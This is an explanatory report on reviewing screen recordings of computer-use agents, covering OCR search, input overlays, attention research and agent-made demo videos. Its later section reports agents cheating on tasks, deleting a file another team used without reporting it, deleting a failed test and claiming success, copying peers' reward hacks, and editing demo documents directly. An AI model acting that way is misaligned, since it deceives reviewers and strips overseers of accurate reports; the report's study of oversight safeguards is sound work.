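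The same arrangement could work for one long session in which an agent repeats a procedure, such as filing 50 expense claims. A grid of the 50 completed forms would let a reviewer compare the same field across all of them. The agent may carry a mistake from one claim to the next, so each picture should show its place in the original sequence.

Screen size limits how many recordings a reviewer can compare. Five attempts in a three-by-two grid on a 1920-by-1080 screen would each be 640 pixels wide, and the renewal box (B) would shrink to about 7 pixels across. People also can't read five pages at once. The viewer would work better if it paused all the recordings at each matching step and let the reviewer enlarge them one by one.

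## Searching recordings by the text on screen

Text is hard to follow in fast-forward, but software can recognize it and build an index. A reviewer can then type "total" and jump to the frames that contain the word. Text search works on any recording with legible words, whereas looking up a document's history in Chronicle requires the program to have logged its own changes.

### From pixels to an index

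Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a word into characters that a computer can search. A typical system works as follows:

1. It samples frames, for example one every 10 seconds.
2. It drops frames that are the same, or nearly the same, as the one before.
3. It runs OCR on the frames that remain.
4. It stores each word with its time and its position on the screen.
5. When someone searches for a word, it returns the matching moments.

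The result resembles the index of a book, with times instead of page numbers. Part of the index for the worked session might look like this:

| Word | Time in recording | Top left corner of the word, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| delivery | 18:30 | 410, 522 |
| renewal | 19:10 | 436, 760 |
| total | 18:30 | 1180, 640 |
| total | 19:10 | 1204, 812 |

A search for "total" returns the basket at 18:30 and the checkout page at 19:10, and the position lets the player highlight the word.

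Sampling every 10 seconds cuts the worked session from 24,000 frames to 240. Dropping near-duplicates saves more work but can lose small edits. If frames that differ in less than 1% of their pixels counted as duplicates, the frame with the wrong digit (C) would be dropped, and the index would keep the cell's old contents. Dropping only identical frames avoids this, but saves little if the screen shows a blinking cursor or a clock with seconds.

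### Recall and screenpipe

Recall is a Windows 11 feature for searching what has been on a computer's screen. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, the feature periodically takes a snapshot if the screen has changed since the last one, and arranges the snapshots on a timeline. Pureinfotech's *Windows Recall* puts the interval at about five seconds. Recall runs OCR locally, according to Microsoft, and users can search for text or images by describing them in ordinary language.

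Recall is a poor fit for many agent sessions. It runs only on certain newer PCs, and it does not save sessions viewed through several common remote desktop programs, so it would not record an agent working on a remote machine if the user watched through one of them.

The open-source recorder screenpipe captures the screen in response to events, such as a click, a window switch or a pause in typing. If nothing happens, it captures every five seconds. Its documentation estimates 3,840 frames in eight hours, compared with 28,800 at one frame a second. Another page of the documentation describes a fixed rate of one frame a second, or one every two seconds on a Mac, so a reviewer needs to know which version made a recording.

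For most programs, screenpipe doesn't need OCR. It reads the accessibility tree and runs OCR only if the tree contains no text. This is faster and avoids misread letters, but it can leave gaps:

- The recorder reads the tree of the focused window only. If the warning (D) came from another program, the screenshot could show it while the index left it out.
- A spreadsheet that draws its cells on a canvas may still provide labels for its menus. Those labels would be enough to prevent OCR, so the wrong digit might not be searchable.

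The event triggers suit an agent that uses the computer's ordinary mouse and keyboard input. An agent that sends commands directly to the browser may not produce those events, so its recording would consist mostly of the five-second captures.

An earlier product, Rewind, also recorded continuously and used OCR to make everything searchable. According to Asplund's *Why Meta bought Limitless*, it launched in November 2022, and its maker later renamed itself Limitless and moved into wearable devices. Meta then bought the company. Siroker's *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (2025) announced that an update would disable Rewind's screen and audio capture from December 19, 2025.

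### Finding one's own past work

*ScreenTrack* (Hu and Lee, 2020) tested whether a history of screenshots helps people find a web page again. Twenty students browsed for furniture, chose their favourite products and then had to reopen the pages. They used a time-lapse of screenshots taken every five seconds to find the furniture for one room. For the other room, they could use any other method, including browser history and web searches.

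Participants took 27.1 seconds on average to find a page with ScreenTrack and 42.9 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference. Those who played the time-lapse from the beginning took longer than those who dragged the slider. Hu and Lee report no success rate, but they collected a time for all 60 searches in each condition, which suggests that every search succeeded.

ScreenTrack relies on people recognising a page by its appearance and has no text search. Hu and Lee warn that it may work less well for text documents, which look alike, and that searching by query may suit longer histories better.

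Huang and Huang (2025) tested IRCHIVER, a recorder with text search. Twelve people chose investments and planned a trip. Two to seven days later, they tried to reconstruct their decisions and find the pages they had relied on, using IRCHIVER for half of the tasks and any other method for the rest.

| Task | Average time with IRCHIVER | Average time with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 323 seconds | 347 seconds |
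| Trip planning | 165 seconds | 203 seconds |

Neither difference was statistically significant. After seeing a record of their first session, participants rated their own success in finding the original pages. For investments, the median rating was 7 out of 7 with IRCHIVER and 5.5 without it, a significant difference. The difference for trip planning was not significant.

Participants in both studies were looking for pages they had seen themselves. All twelve IRCHIVER users began with a query, and nine said they based it on what they remembered about the task, though one found it tricky to remember the right keyword. A reviewer of an agent's recording has no such memory and has to take search terms from the user's request and the agent's final message. In the worked session, those sources would suggest "paper", "total" and the price, none of which leads directly to the warning.

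Ten of the twelve participants also felt more confident with IRCHIVER. One said, "I'm sure I'm not forgetting anything", but another lost confidence after finding that some important screenshots were missing. Someone reviewing an agent recording may have no way to tell that a screenshot is missing, and so may trust an incomplete recording.

### What the index misses

The index misses text that appears only between sampled frames. The chance of capturing a piece of text is calculated the same way as for evenly spaced keyframes. With one frame every 10 seconds, the 4-second warning has a 40% chance of being indexed. The table also shows the delivery plan (A).

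| Interval between frames | Delivery plan | Warning | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An empty search result is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a 4-second warning appeared, and searches for exactly the right word in an index with one frame every 10 seconds. Even if OCR never makes a mistake, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to

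(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375, or about 38%.

OCR can misread letters that are tiny or close in colour to the background. If it reads 98% of characters correctly and errors are independent, it reads "renew" correctly about 90% of the time and "subscription" about 78% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in the text that is hardest to read, such as the grey print under a checkout button. If the page doesn't change, running OCR on another frame may just repeat the same error.

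Shrinking screenshots makes this worse. Hu and Lee stored images at 40% of the screen's resolution, which was enough to recognise a sofa, but at that scale letters 12 pixels high would be about 5 pixels high.

Video compression can blur the edges of small letters. A program that indexes while it records can avoid this by running OCR before it compresses the image. In screenpipe's published code, OCR runs on the original image, which takes up about 6 megabytes uncompressed, before the program saves it as a JPEG of about 80 kilobytes. Anyone who indexes a finished video has only the compressed frames to work with.

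Text search misses information that isn't shown as words. OCR can read the label "automatic renewal" but doesn't detect whether the box beside it is ticked (B). It also doesn't detect that a bin icon means "delete" or that a form field is outlined in red. A search tool that recognises images may help with icons, but it may miss a ticked box that is only 20 pixels wide.

**Text off the screen.** OCR reads only visible text, so it misses terms further down a page if the agent never scrolled to them. Huang and Huang therefore also index the page's source, although the source can omit text inside images and content that the page generates as it runs. Reviewers need OCR text and source text labeled separately, because the agent may never have seen text in the source.

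### Search and inspection

Reviewers won't search for a delivery plan they don't know exists, but they may still notice it while searching for something else. If the index contains the basket, a search for "total" opens a frame that also shows the delivery plan, though a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted total can miss the plan. In the IRCHIVER study, one participant searched for "Havana Hotel", saw Airbnb pages among the results and then searched for "Airbnb".

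Search can also help compare two parts of a session. If the reviewer searches for the amount on the order confirmation, the results should include the spreadsheet it came from. If they don't, the agent may have typed a wrong digit, OCR may have misread the cell, or the sampling may have missed it. The reviewer then has to open the spreadsheet frame to check.

Text search also depends on exact wording. RuVector's *OSpipe* documentation, which describes a proposed replacement for screenpipe's search, gives the example of a search for "auth discussion" that won't find "we talked about login security". Searching by meaning, as Recall does, could connect "extra charges" with a delivery plan. The reviewer would still need to think of searching for extra charges, and a system that ranks frames by similarity can return its closest matches even when nothing relevant happened.

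### Standing queries

A standing query is a search that the software runs automatically on every recording. A list of these queries might include "renew", "delete", "payment", "subscribe" and "failed". With the list in place, the reviewer doesn't have to think of these risks each time.

Existing tools can do something similar. In screenpipe, a "pipe" is a text file of instructions that an AI agent carries out on a schedule. A pipe can search the recorded text and send a notification, and one of the built-in pipes looks for to-do items. A user could write a pipe that searches each new session for risky words, though a fixed search would be more predictable than letting an AI decide which matches to report.

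The table shows how the list above would perform on the worked session with one frame every 10 seconds, assuming perfect OCR and a checkout page that stays on screen for at least 10 seconds.

| Error | Would the standing queries find it? |
|---|---|
| A: delivery plan | No, unless someone adds a term such as "plan", and then only a 30% chance |
| B: renewal box | They find the label, but the reviewer has to check the box |
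| C: wrong digit | No |
| D: warning | At most a 40% chance, and only if it uses a listed word |
| E: failed save | No, because nothing appears on screen |

The renewal box is the best case for this method because its label is in the index even though the action log has no entry for it. The query has to match words with different endings, since a search for the exact word "renew" would miss "renewal".

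Common words can produce too many results. If every page of the shop has "payment methods" at the bottom, a search for that phrase could match all 150 frames sampled during the 25 minutes the agent spends there. Grouping the results by page would help, and Huang and Huang already group screenshots that share a web address. A filter could also use the stored positions to keep only words near a click. That would find a click on "Delete" but discard the renewal label, because the agent never clicked there.

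A longer list catches more, but only for risks that someone has thought of. A search tool could also list words that appear in few frames and not in the user's request. This second list might include "delivery plan", if a frame captured it, but also the name of every product the agent scrolled past.

### Passwords and private messages

An index makes private text as easy to find as public text. An agent that opens a user's email to look up an order number may leave dozens of unrelated subject lines in the recording, and anyone with access to the index could search them. Password fields usually show dots, so OCR can't recover the password. But screenpipe's database also has a table for keystrokes and copied text, so a recorder of this kind may need to protect those records as well as its screenshots.

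Microsoft limits what Recall saves and who can view it. Recall saves snapshots only if the user opts in, and it encrypts them. To open them, users have to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in feature. A filter, on by default, discards snapshots when it detects sensitive information. Users can also exclude programs and, in supported browsers, websites. The website filter applies only to the page being viewed, so snapshots can still show parts of an excluded site in the browser's history or inside another page.

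These protections have had problems. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract data from an unencrypted database. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and social security numbers* describes a test in which an early version saved credit card and Social Security numbers with the filter on. In 2026, Hagenah built a tool that could extract data from the redesigned version, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

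By October 2026, Microsoft was also testing Context Vault, an app that takes no automatic screenshots. Users add material by hand, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. This is more private but would be little use for reviewing an agent, because the user would have to know in advance what to save.

The screenpipe database stays on the user's computer but is not encrypted by default. Users can exclude sensitive programs from recording, and can limit each pipe to certain programs, window titles and hours. One example rule blocks windows with "password" in the title, which would not block a window called "Sign in". The search service accepts connections only from the same computer, but an agent working on that computer may be able to reach it.

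Privacy filters can also remove evidence. Recall doesn't take snapshots of a web page with a visible credit card field, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*. If the checkout page in the worked session asked for a card number, the same filter would leave no picture of the renewal box, and a search for "renewal" would find nothing. Blacking out only the card field would protect the number and keep the renewal box visible to the reviewer.

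## Showing the cursor, clicks and keystrokes

Text search can take a reviewer to the word "renewal", but it doesn't show whether the agent clicked there. A player can show this by drawing the agent's input over the picture. There are six common kinds of overlay:

- An *enlarged cursor* is a bigger or brighter pointer than the usual one.
- A *click ripple* is a circle that spreads or fades at the point of a click.
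- A *drag path* is a line or arrow from where a drag began to where it ended.
- A *key display* prints the keys, such as "Ctrl+S" or a typed number.
- An *action label* names the action in words, such as "Click Place order".
- A *target box* outlines the button or field that the action was meant for.

When a person works, a viewer can see actions coming because the mouse crosses the screen before each click and letters appear one at a time. An agent may click at a pair of coordinates without visibly moving the cursor there, and all the digits of a number can appear in a spreadsheet cell between one frame and the next. Without an overlay showing these inputs, the reviewer has to guess why the screen changed.

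### Overlays in current tools

Playwright's *Screencast* describes a recorder that can draw a cursor, a marker at the point of action, a box over the target and a label. Each annotation lasts half a second by default, or about 0.06 seconds when played at eight times normal speed, which is too short to read a label. A player that draws overlays during playback could show them for longer.

Playwright draws a cursor that glides from the last action to the next one, which prepares the viewer for the click. The agent may never have moved the mouse along that path, so if the drawn cursor crosses a menu that normally opens on hover and the menu stays shut, that isn't necessarily an error.

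Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can save a session as an animated GIF. OpenSkillIndex's *chrome-gif-recorder*, third-party instructions for the recording tool, lists orange circles for clicks, red arrows for drags, black action labels and a progress bar. The instructions limit recordings to 90 seconds, so the tool suits a short demonstration better than a 40-minute session.

Browser Use, a toolkit for web agents, also makes GIFs. It joins a task's screenshots in order instead of recording video, according to its *Get task GIF*. A copy of the code on Glama shows that it can draw text over the frames.

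Some tools can keep labels separate from the picture. The testing tool CodeceptJS can burn captions into the video, write them to a subtitle file, or both. A reviewer can switch subtitles off to see what is underneath, but can't remove burned-in captions. This matters because labels can hide parts of the page. Playwright puts its label in the top right corner by default, where it could cover a website's warning.

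Another approach is to mark what changed on screen instead of what the agent did. The browser automation tool agent-browser can produce a sheet of still frames with the changed regions highlighted. These highlights could draw attention to the warning (D), which doesn't correspond to any agent action.

### Where viewers look

Most experiments on visual cues come from education, where researchers add arrows, frames or colour to a lesson to direct students' attention. They call this cueing or signalling. A cue can change where people look without changing what they remember or what else they notice.

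In *Attention guidance in learning from a complex animation* (2010), de Koning, Tabbers and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they watched a heart animation lasting just over two minutes. One group saw everything except the heart valves dimmed. According to de Koning's thesis, among the 37 students analysed, that group directed 32% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on something) at the valves, compared with 26% for students who saw no cue. The difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

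Most of the effect came in the first 22 seconds, when the shares were 44% and 21%. After that, the two groups did not differ significantly. *Cueing complex animations* similarly found that viewers followed colour cues less after they had seen the animation once. Overlays on an agent recording reappear with each action, so they might hold attention better than a constant spotlight, but a reviewer could also learn to ignore them after many clicks.

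*An eye tracking comparison of external pointing cues and internal continuous cues* found that cues had to be synchronised with the events they marked, which is another reason to align the log with the video.

A cue can also draw attention away from the rest of the screen. In *An eye-tracking study of cueing effects in multimedia learning*, parts of a diagram changed colour as the narrator mentioned them, and viewers spent less time on the less relevant areas. That helps a student, but a reviewer may need to look at an area that seemed irrelevant, such as the one around the renewal box (B).

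### What viewers remember

Cues improve memory a little on average. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) pooled experiments on lessons with and without cues. The effect on retention (remembering what the lesson said) was *d* = 0.27, from 25 articles with 2,910 participants. The effect on transfer (applying the lesson to a new problem) was *d* = 0.34, from 29 articles with 3,204 participants. An effect of 0.27 means the average learner with cues scored higher on retention than about 61% of learners without them.

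*Effects of cueing interventions on online learning outcomes* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 studies with 5,049 participants. Visual cues had an average effect of 0.26 (Hedges' *g*, a measure similar to *d*), but individual results ranged from −0.66 to 1.45. For all types of cue combined, the average effect in instructional videos was only 0.17. Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables, so these averages are approximate.

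An experiment with a software tutorial found a stronger effect. In *Is it not too redundant?*, Désiron, Endres and Schneider (2026) showed each of 101 students one of five versions of a 23-minute Photoshop screen recording. The simplest version labeled the tools, and each of the others added more frames around the tools or the workspace. Students who saw more cues scored higher, a trend that accounted for 11.5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in retention and 14.4% in transfer (partial eta squared). Every version had some cues, so the study can't show how much the labels themselves helped.

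Simply showing the cursor may not help viewers much. In *What is my teacher talking about?*, Emhardt, Jarodzka and colleagues (2022) showed 124 people an 18-minute recorded lecture with or without the teacher's mouse cursor, and with or without a dot marking where the teacher was looking. The cursor had almost no effect on recall (eta squared = 0.001) or transfer (0.00006). The study could have missed a small effect, but it gives no reason to expect that enlarging a cursor would help much.

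In *Enhancing interactive tutorial effectiveness through visual cueing*, Fernandez and Jamet (2016) added arrows to a tutorial on using a web service. Learners remembered more of the spoken explanation but were no better at carrying out the procedure. They also spent less time re-examining the screen during pauses. A reviewer might notice the renewal box during such a pause, so an overlay that makes the recording easier to follow could make the review less thorough.

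### What viewers notice outside the cue

The clearest warning comes from surgery, where a display can draw hidden anatomy over the camera picture. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews studies of whether people notice things they were not told to expect. Three of them compared displays with and without an overlay:

| What participants did | Unexpected object | Noticed without overlay | Noticed with overlay |
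|---|---|---|---|
| Steered a camera through a model | A screw or a displaced nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Looked for an aneurysm in a model head | A surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Watched a video of surgery | A swab near the edge | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

In the first study, the overlay made people more accurate at steering but far less likely to notice anything else. The third study is closer to reviewing a recording, because the participants only watched. It found no substantial difference, but the study was small. A rough 95% interval for the overlay's effect on noticing the swab runs from 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better.

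The viewers' task mattered more. Only 3 of the 39 viewers who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. A reviewer trying to follow 160 labelled actions may be more like the viewers who were counting.

*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests putting guidance beside the picture instead of over it. This keeps the guidance from covering the picture but may not solve the attention problem. In the aneurysm study, only 4 of 10 people noticed the clip when the guidance was on a separate screen.

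Researchers have tested something very like a target box on breast X-rays. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained people with no medical background to look for cancers in images where red boxes marked suspicious areas. Of every 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 outside one, and 20 in images with no box. Kunar and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that correct boxes helped, but that people missed more cancers when the box was wrong or absent than when they never had boxes.

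Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched the image before seeing the boxes. When people could choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. A reviewer could similarly watch important pages without overlays and then turn the overlays on. However, another study that Kunar describes found that people search less of an image the first time if they expect help later.

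Warnings help only partly. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning about the boxes made no difference. A strong warning reduced both misses and false alarms when half the images contained a mass. It reduced only false alarms when 10% of the images contained one, and errors in a good agent's sessions would also be rare.

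None of these experiments used recordings of computer-use agents. They suggest that overlays would help people follow an agent's actions, but they don't show whether reviewers would find more of its errors.

### Commanded and received input

The action log lists only what the agent commanded, so an overlay drawn from it can show input that the program received differently or not at all. For example, if an agent sends Ctrl+S to save a spreadsheet while another window has keyboard focus, the key display will still show "Ctrl+S", although the spreadsheet never received it.

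A page that moves just before a click can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose an agent is about to click "Checkout", a button 40 pixels high and centred at (960, 720). A "Remove" button of the same size is 60 pixels above it.

1. At 0.0 seconds, the agent receives a screenshot with "Checkout" at (960, 720).
2. At 1.8 seconds, a banner loads at the top and pushes the page down by 60 pixels. "Remove" is now at (960, 720).
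3. At 2.0 seconds, the software clicks at (960, 720), as the agent asked.
4. At 2.3 seconds, the basket is empty.

The click hit "Remove", and the ripple appears there if the player draws it on the video frame from 2.0 seconds. If the player draws it on the agent's last screenshot, the ripple appears on "Checkout", and a reviewer who then sees an empty basket in the next picture could reasonably blame the shop. A label based on the agent's intention would read "Click Checkout" whichever image the player uses.

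This is mainly a risk for agents that click at coordinates, without Playwright's check that a named element is stable.

In this case, recording input inside the page, as Steel does, would show that "Remove" received the click. The player could then draw commanded and received clicks in different colours, and a command's marker could stay hollow if it had no matching received event.

An action can fail even when the application receives the input correctly. For example, a spreadsheet may turn the typed characters "3-4" into a date, so the reviewer also has to look at the cell.

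### What overlays show in the worked session

Overlays are most helpful for spotting the wrong digit (C). Suppose the order cost $284.90 and the agent typed 294.90. The number may be small on screen and appear in a single frame, but a key display can show it in large type long enough to read. The player could show the order confirmation alongside for comparison.

The agent doesn't touch the renewal checkbox, so it never gets an overlay. On the checkout page, the ripple, the label and the target box all mark the "Place order" button. If that button is 900 pixels from the checkbox on a 24-inch monitor, they are about 25 centimetres apart. Someone looking at the button from a normal distance can't tell whether a 20-pixel checkbox is ticked. A spotlight that dims the rest of the page would make the checkbox even harder to see.

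Like an action list, the overlay labels the delivery plan (A) only if the agent added it, and it doesn't label the warning. If the shop added the plan, the overlay in the basket marks the button that leads to the checkout instead. The key display may mislead viewers about the failed save (E), because a large "Ctrl+S" makes the save look more certain than the screen does.

### Secrets in key displays

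A key display drawn from the action log can show a password that the page hides behind dots, and anyone who receives the video can read it. Labels can also reveal the password if they include the typed text, and a subtitle file would make it searchable.

Whether a key display reveals a password also depends on who types it. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome pauses at a login page and asks the user to take over. A display based on the agent's log would then leave out the password, but one that captures all keyboard input on the computer would show it. Anthropic also warns that the extension's GIFs capture everything visible in the browser, including account details, and advises users to review them before sharing.

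The safest option is to hide all typed text and show only its length, as Steel's log does, but this also hides the wrong digit. Hiding text only in password fields would keep the digit visible, but one-time codes and access keys often go into ordinary text fields. Also, a log that contains only coordinates and characters doesn't record what kind of field the agent was using.

Masking should also depend on both the field the agent meant to use and the field that received the text. If the agent clicks the password field but keyboard focus stays in the username field, the password it types appears on the page in plain text. The software would then have to blur that part of the recording as well as mask the key display.

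## Recordings selected and edited by the agent under review

An agent that makes its own recording chooses which parts of its work the reviewer will see. The reviewer may not be able to tell that something was left out, whereas a password masked by software leaves a visible gap.

A *full session recording* runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. A *demonstration* is a recording the agent chooses to make, covering only what it chooses to show. Coding agents make demonstrations to show that the software they have just changed works.

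### Cursor and Warp

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave each of its cloud agents a virtual machine with a desktop. The agent tries out the software it has changed and opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a person can accept or reject. It supplies videos, screenshots and logs with the request, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*. Cursor explains on its user forum that the agent keeps working on anything that is broken and records the video once it has finished.

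A video can be missing for reasons other than concealment by the agent. In *Cursor iOS doesn't create demo videos*, ZoellaB reported a missing video, and a reply on Cursor's behalf explained that agents don't always record demos and do so more reliably when asked. Another forum thread, *Cloud agents demo recordings aren't working*, describes a fault that kept one model from reaching the desktop.

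Warp, another maker of coding agents, has its agents start and stop their own recordings. According to Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, software cuts the stretches where the agent was planning, waiting or idle from the finished recording, then draws clicks, drags and key presses permanently onto the picture. A recording stops automatically at 10 minutes or 1 GiB. If the user cancels the conversation while the agent is recording, Warp discards the video, so a user who stops an agent because it is doing something alarming loses the footage of it.

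Warp automatically attaches the videos and up to ten screenshots to a pull request. According to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*, the agent picks the relevant ones when a user asks it to share them elsewhere, such as in a Slack message.

Both companies make strong claims for these videos, but neither supports them with review times or counts of missed errors. On its forum, Cursor promises that people can "review in seconds", and its *The next level of autonomy* uses the slogan "Demos over diffs" (a diff is the list of changed lines). Warp calls its videos "concrete proof". The demand for faster review is real, though, because agents working on their own create more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges, as Nelle and Robbins report in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*.

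### What a demonstration shows and leaves out

A demonstration shows that the software did something once, on the path shown in the video. Sometimes that is all a reviewer needs. In one of Warp's examples, an agent reproduces a bug in which pressing Ctrl+C fails to return the cursor to the prompt, and a video of the bug is enough to show that it exists. Forestwalk's *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos* argues that video can also reveal flickering, confusing sequences of screens and needless animation that a screenshot would not show.

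A claim that a feature works is harder to support with a video, because it covers cases the video doesn't show. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that changed a label to show how many errors a code file contained. The agent tested one file with several errors and one with none, but by their account the video showed only the clean file. A reviewer would have to trust that the label also worked for the file with errors.

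The software in the video may also differ from the software the user receives. In another of their examples, the agent bypassed a feature flag, a setting that controls whether a feature is available, to test a page. It restored the flag before submitting the code. This is a reasonable way to test, but the video shows the page with the flag bypassed. The video also can't show whether the code change broke a page the agent never opened.

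Failed attempts are easy to leave out, even with no intention to deceive. Argent, a tool that lets agents operate and record apps, has the agent bring the app to the right starting state before recording starts, so the recording doesn't show any trouble the agent had getting there.

Retakes can make an unreliable feature look reliable. If a feature works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a single recording has a 30% chance of showing success. An agent that can record up to five times and keep the best attempt has a chance of

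1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Warp's editing could also remove failures. Its software tracks each "successful interaction" and keeps only the periods with interaction. If it doesn't track failed clicks, it may cut them along with the idle time.

In the worked session, suppose the agent selects 20 of its 160 steps that show it finding the paper, setting the quantity, viewing the order confirmation, entering the cost and saving the spreadsheet. Each one matches something the user asked for. The wrong digit (C) is visible, and a reviewer can catch it by comparing it with the confirmation. But the selection omits the basket with the delivery plan (A) and the checkout page with the renewal box (B). It also cuts the warning (D) along with the waiting time, and the failed save (E) looks like a success.

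### The argument about self-selection

The case against relying on a demonstration has three premises:

1. The reviewer relies on a selection from the session.
2. The agent under review makes that selection.
3. Even an honest agent can leave out an error it didn't notice.

If all three hold, a demonstration without visible errors is weak evidence that the rest of the session went well.

Whether reviewers rely on the agent's selection depends on what else they look at. Cursor's *Capabilities* describes transcripts that include the agent's tool calls, and a way for users to take over the agent's desktop and try the software themselves. Code reviewers also have the diff, which lists every changed line, including any the agent chose not to demonstrate, but someone whose agent has ordered paper has no equivalent record.

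People may not use these records. One user on Cursor's forum liked the diff view but doubted they would check it while running several long tasks. A slogan such as "Demos over diffs" encourages reviewers to favor the agent's selection over the complete list of changes.

The agent controls much of the selection because it decides when to record and what to do on camera. Warp removes some of that control by editing and attaching recordings automatically. The remaining control matters most if agents tend to make their work look better than it is, and several 2026 results show that some do.

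Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A demonstration of that task could truthfully show the free space while leaving out the deletion.

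Rates in real use seem to be lower than most of these. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to look for agents that oversold their success in real coding sessions. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Its summary listed the successful conversions and left out the deletion. An agent editing a video of its own work could leave out the same kind of step.

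Neither Gray Swan nor Zhang measured demonstration videos, so their figures can't be used as a rate of misleading videos. The rates they did measure depend heavily on the choice of model. Even at 1.8%, a team that runs 1,000 agent sessions a month would get about 18 severe cases.

The reviewer's acceptance rules may make cheating more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. A team that accepts any change with a convincing video sets a similar rule.

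An honest agent can still leave out an error it hasn't noticed. If the agent in the worked session never registered the delivery plan, it has no reason to show the basket. An agent can also misunderstand what it was allowed to do, and it won't think to point out an action it believes was fine. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests, the models often described the actions as permitted. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that some may have genuinely misunderstood.

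However, an honest agent has no reason to hide its mistakes, so some, such as the wrong digit, will appear in the video by accident. This makes demonstrations more useful than the three premises suggest, particularly for finding errors in the final result.

### A short video that people watch

Defenders of demonstrations can reply that a short video someone watches is better than a full recording nobody opens. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose reviewers watch 90% of two-minute demonstrations but only 5% of 40-minute recordings. If one error in five appears in the demonstration, reviewers will have it on screen in

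0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

of cases, compared with at most 5% for the full recording. But if the agent's choices keep all but one error in twenty out of the video, the figure falls to 4.5% and the advantage is gone.

The reply is a good argument for short videos, but it doesn't show that the agent should choose what goes into them. Another program could make an equally short selection. Users also don't always watch short videos. One user who praised Cursor's new agents called the video "a nice to have" and hadn't really tried it. A polished video might raise reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

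### Safeguards

*Recording by the surrounding system* keeps the agent from deciding when recording starts and stops. The recorder runs for the whole session and saves the result where the agent can't change it.

*Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) describes Showboat, a tool that helps an agent write a document demonstrating its work. The agent supplies the commands, and Showboat runs them and inserts their actual output. This should stop an agent from inventing results, but Willison found that agents sometimes edited the document directly. Showboat also has a command that removes the latest section if something goes wrong, so a failed attempt can disappear even when the agent isn't cheating. Another command reruns the whole document to check that nothing has changed, which could expose a false output, but only for work that is safe to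 repeat.

The recording must also still exist when someone wants to check it. The cloud company Upstash, for example, keeps its browser recordings for 14 days.

Visible marks at the cuts let a demonstration stay short without looking complete. Warp lists overlays for keys, typing, scrolling, clicks and drags, but none for cuts. A useful mark would show how much time and how many actions were removed, and link to that point in the full recording. Viewers could then tell a cut with no actions ("Cut: 50 seconds, no actions") from one with many ("Cut: 4 minutes, 31 actions").

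The mark should also show whether the screen changed, so that it covers events like the warning. The video also needs marks at the beginning and end, since the agent may have done most of its work before it started recording.

Selection by a separate model keeps the agent from choosing the evidence about itself. STRML's *cc-pr-videos*, a plug-in for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a small example. After an agent opens a pull request and its session ends, the plug-in starts a new Claude session that studies the request, tries the new feature in a browser and records the result.

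The new session didn't write the code, but it starts from the pull request, so it may test only what the first agent chose to mention. It also records a new demonstration, which leaves out earlier failures as the first agent's own video would. A better selector would start from the user's request and the full recording, with instructions to look for faults. Warp's *Engineering* blog promotes "adversarial review agents" as one of three ways to cut review time.

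Vaid's experiments give another reason to keep the agent's own account away from the selector. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These agents were doing tasks rather than choosing evidence, so the results don't give an error rate for selectors, but they show how easily one model's bad example can influence another.

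*Random checks of omitted steps* need no judgement about which steps matter. Suppose the demonstration shows 20 of the worked session's 160 steps, and exactly one of the other 140 holds the error. A reviewer who checks 14 of those at random has a chance of

14 ÷ 140 = 10%

of opening the right one. The chance is higher if several steps show an error. If *k* of the 140 do, and the reviewer checks *n*, the chance of opening at least one is

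1 − C(140 − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(140, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Omitted steps checked | One step shows an error | Three steps show an error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 27% |
| 35 | 25% | 58% |
| 70 | 50% | 88% |
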